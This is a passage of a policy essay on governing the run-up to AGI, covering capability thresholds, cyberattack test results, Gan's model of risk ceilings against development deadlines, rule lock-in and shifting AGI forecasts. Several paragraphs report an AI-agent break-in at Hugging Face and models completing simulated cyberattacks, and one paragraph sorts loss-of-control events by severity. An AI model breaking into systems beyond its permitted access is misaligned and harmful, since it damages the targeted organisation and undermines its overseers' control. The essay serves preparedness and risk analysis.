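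Measuring the threshold may be difficult even for insiders. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. That figure shows a large change in how people work, but not what share of the research AI does. Outsiders know even less. The Institute for Progress says that neither California's safety law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face. It also notes that Anthropic's tests suggested its Mythos models had moved AI onto a faster path, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that such disputes can block coordinated action, as they have in climate negotiations.

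Tests also stop measuring the best models' progress once their scores approach 100 per cent. Descriptions of what AI can do go out of date just as quickly. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues wrote that models had limited ability to carry out complex security-related operations on their own, but by July OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

Different companies may also set different thresholds, or none. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as a high risk, added safeguards and limited access to its most sensitive abilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at the same test but, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), triggered no formal response because Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks. A common threshold would have covered both models. Anthropic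 still gave the public some protection by withholding Mythos from general release, but that depended on the company's judgement, and a less careful developer could have released a similar model without breaking any promise.

Finally, a trigger is useless if nobody is ready to respond. Governments need to decide beforehand who will act, with what legal authority and with what money. Developers can also plan for unfinished preparations. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, has promised that if its models pass certain benchmarks before its tests for dangerous abilities are ready, it will halt development until the tests are ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this promise, but it also criticises a commitment to pause "in the worst case" for not specifying when a pause would start or what would end it.

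Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. The researchers prefer to use indicators to prompt a new assessment, but officials could assess the evidence and then do nothing. One compromise is to have the trigger set a deadline for a decision, and to apply a temporary safeguard if officials miss it.

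### Limits on risk and limits on delay

Even with a well-designed trigger, a regulator must still decide what to promise. It might promise to limit the monthly chance of catastrophe, or to limit how long development can be delayed, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a regulator may be unable to promise both, because nobody knows how productive safety research is.

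Gan's model measures time from the point when AI can fully automate software engineering, whether that happens in 2028 or 2045. At full speed, a laboratory then needs 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts, as in Gan's other model. The deadline is 12 months later, or 30 months from the start. The combined risk of catastrophe from three companies is capped at about 5 per cent a month. Without safety research, the risk from just running the final AI model would be 57 times that limit.

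Safety research therefore has to halve the danger almost six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the total of 17.2 months would fit within 30. But if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as that (17.2 divided by 30), no rule can satisfy both promises.

A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" comes fairly close to that limit. The laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development plan a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves more for further safety research. The laboratory keeps both promises if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 per cent, compared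 with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service and get nothing for the first 30 months.

In this model, rules tied to dates, such as a 12-month pause or a fixed share of computing power for safety, determine roughly when the next system will arrive but not how safe it will be. If safety research achieves nothing, one of the fixed-share rules that Gan tests raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer running dangerous models. A ceiling on risk limits the danger but lets the delay grow. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, Gan's laboratory needs 25 months of delay to stay under the ceiling. If it is a quarter as productive, the laboratory needs 52 months, and a rival might overtake it long before then.

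A ceiling on monthly risk would also not be enough on its own. A 5 per cent monthly risk could add up to 77 per cent over 30 months, so a regulator would need to limit the total as well. Enforcing either limit would require measuring the risk, which nobody can yet do reliably. The 75 per cent figure is again an assumption, and the main results also assume that safety methods developed on early models keep working on stronger ones. If half of that knowledge is lost between models, learning first needs research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Measuring how well safety research works, and how well its results carry over to stronger models, would therefore help a regulator whichever timeline is right.

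### Rules that lock in mistakes

Early rules may target the wrong models. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a new method then achieves the same ability with a tenth as many. The most dangerous new models could fall outside the law while older, weaker ones remained covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommends that lawmakers provide a way to change the threshold and to replace training calculations with another measure.

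That is sensible, but a legislature may need years to amend a law. An agency with the power to rewrite the threshold can move faster, but that power is also easier to misuse. The objection is therefore more serious for detailed technical rules than for a testing body, which can change its tests without a new law.

Waiting can also produce bad rules. The Institute for Progress worries that if a crisis comes before anyone has planned a response, a frightened public will demand crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

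### What happened when a famous forecast moved

People who prepare for an early date also risk losing credibility if nothing happens by then. The scenario *AI 2027*, which lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, is a partial test of this. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI had moved from about 2027 to about 2030. In January 2026 the group complained that the media had misreported its revised forecasts and said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

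AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. This milestone comes before AGI, so the change does not simply cancel out the previous revision. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

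Nobody appears to have measured how all this affected public trust. It did not shut Kokotajlo out of policymaking, since he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Over the same year, federal policy moved towards more oversight. But Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in happened between the first revision and the testimony, and could have revived interest in his warnings even if the revision had damaged his reputation. A pollster could learn more by showing half of a sample the group's record of revisions and then asking everyone how much they trust its next forecast.

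Warning the public that AGI may come early can be worth the risk of a false alarm. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI comes early, and that if it does, a warning raises the chance that the government prepares in time from 10 to 60 per cent. The warning adds 10 percentage points to the overall chance of being prepared (20 per cent of 50). If AGI comes late instead, people remember the false alarm, and the chance that they respond to the next warning falls from 60 to 50 per cent. That lowers the overall chance by 8 points (80 per cent of 10), so the warning is still just worth giving. If the false alarm reduces the later response to 45 per cent, the overall chance falls by 12 points and the warning does more harm than good.

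Warnings tied to events lose less credibility with time than warnings tied to dates. "AGI will arrive in 2027" is wrong if the year passes without it, while "if AI can do half of AI research, we need outside inspectors" can remain true for decades. But Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, warn that without a clear definition of "loss of control", people may raise false alarms over minor incidents. They distinguish events that are fairly easy to contain, events that cause great damage and are hard to contain, and events that are permanent and end in human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in probably belongs in the mildest group. Officials who describe it that way can still treat it as a warning, while keeping stronger terms for worse events.

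### If AGI is a year or two away

A measure that passes the break-even test is worth funding, but it may still leave most of the danger in place. In the earlier example, the testing body averts 0.5 per cent of a $10 trillion loss. Even if AGI is certain to arrive in 2028 and the testing body is ready in time, it saves $50 billion and leaves an expected loss of $9.95 trillion. Ten more equally effective measures would still leave about 95 per cent of the original loss.

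Sarma and colleagues suggest starting with whatever governments can do quickly, in case the shortest forecasts are right. The Institute for Progress says it is arguing only for writing the guidelines, not yet for slowing automated research. Someone who expects superintelligence in early 2028 will find both answers too slow. On that timeline, stricter measures such as the release delay easily pass the test, and limiting policy to what everyone can accept leaves out most of what might work.

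An expiry date can make a strict measure easier to accept. Henrik estimates that over five years, the release delay costs $40 billion more than it is worth. If it lasts only for 2027, when he gives AGI a 0.4 per cent chance of arriving, it costs $10 billion and he values the benefit at $2 billion. That reduces his net loss to $8 billion. Ruth, who gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, values the delay for that year at $25 billion. She could win his vote by supporting something that matters more on his timeline, such as research that will not produce results until the 2040s.
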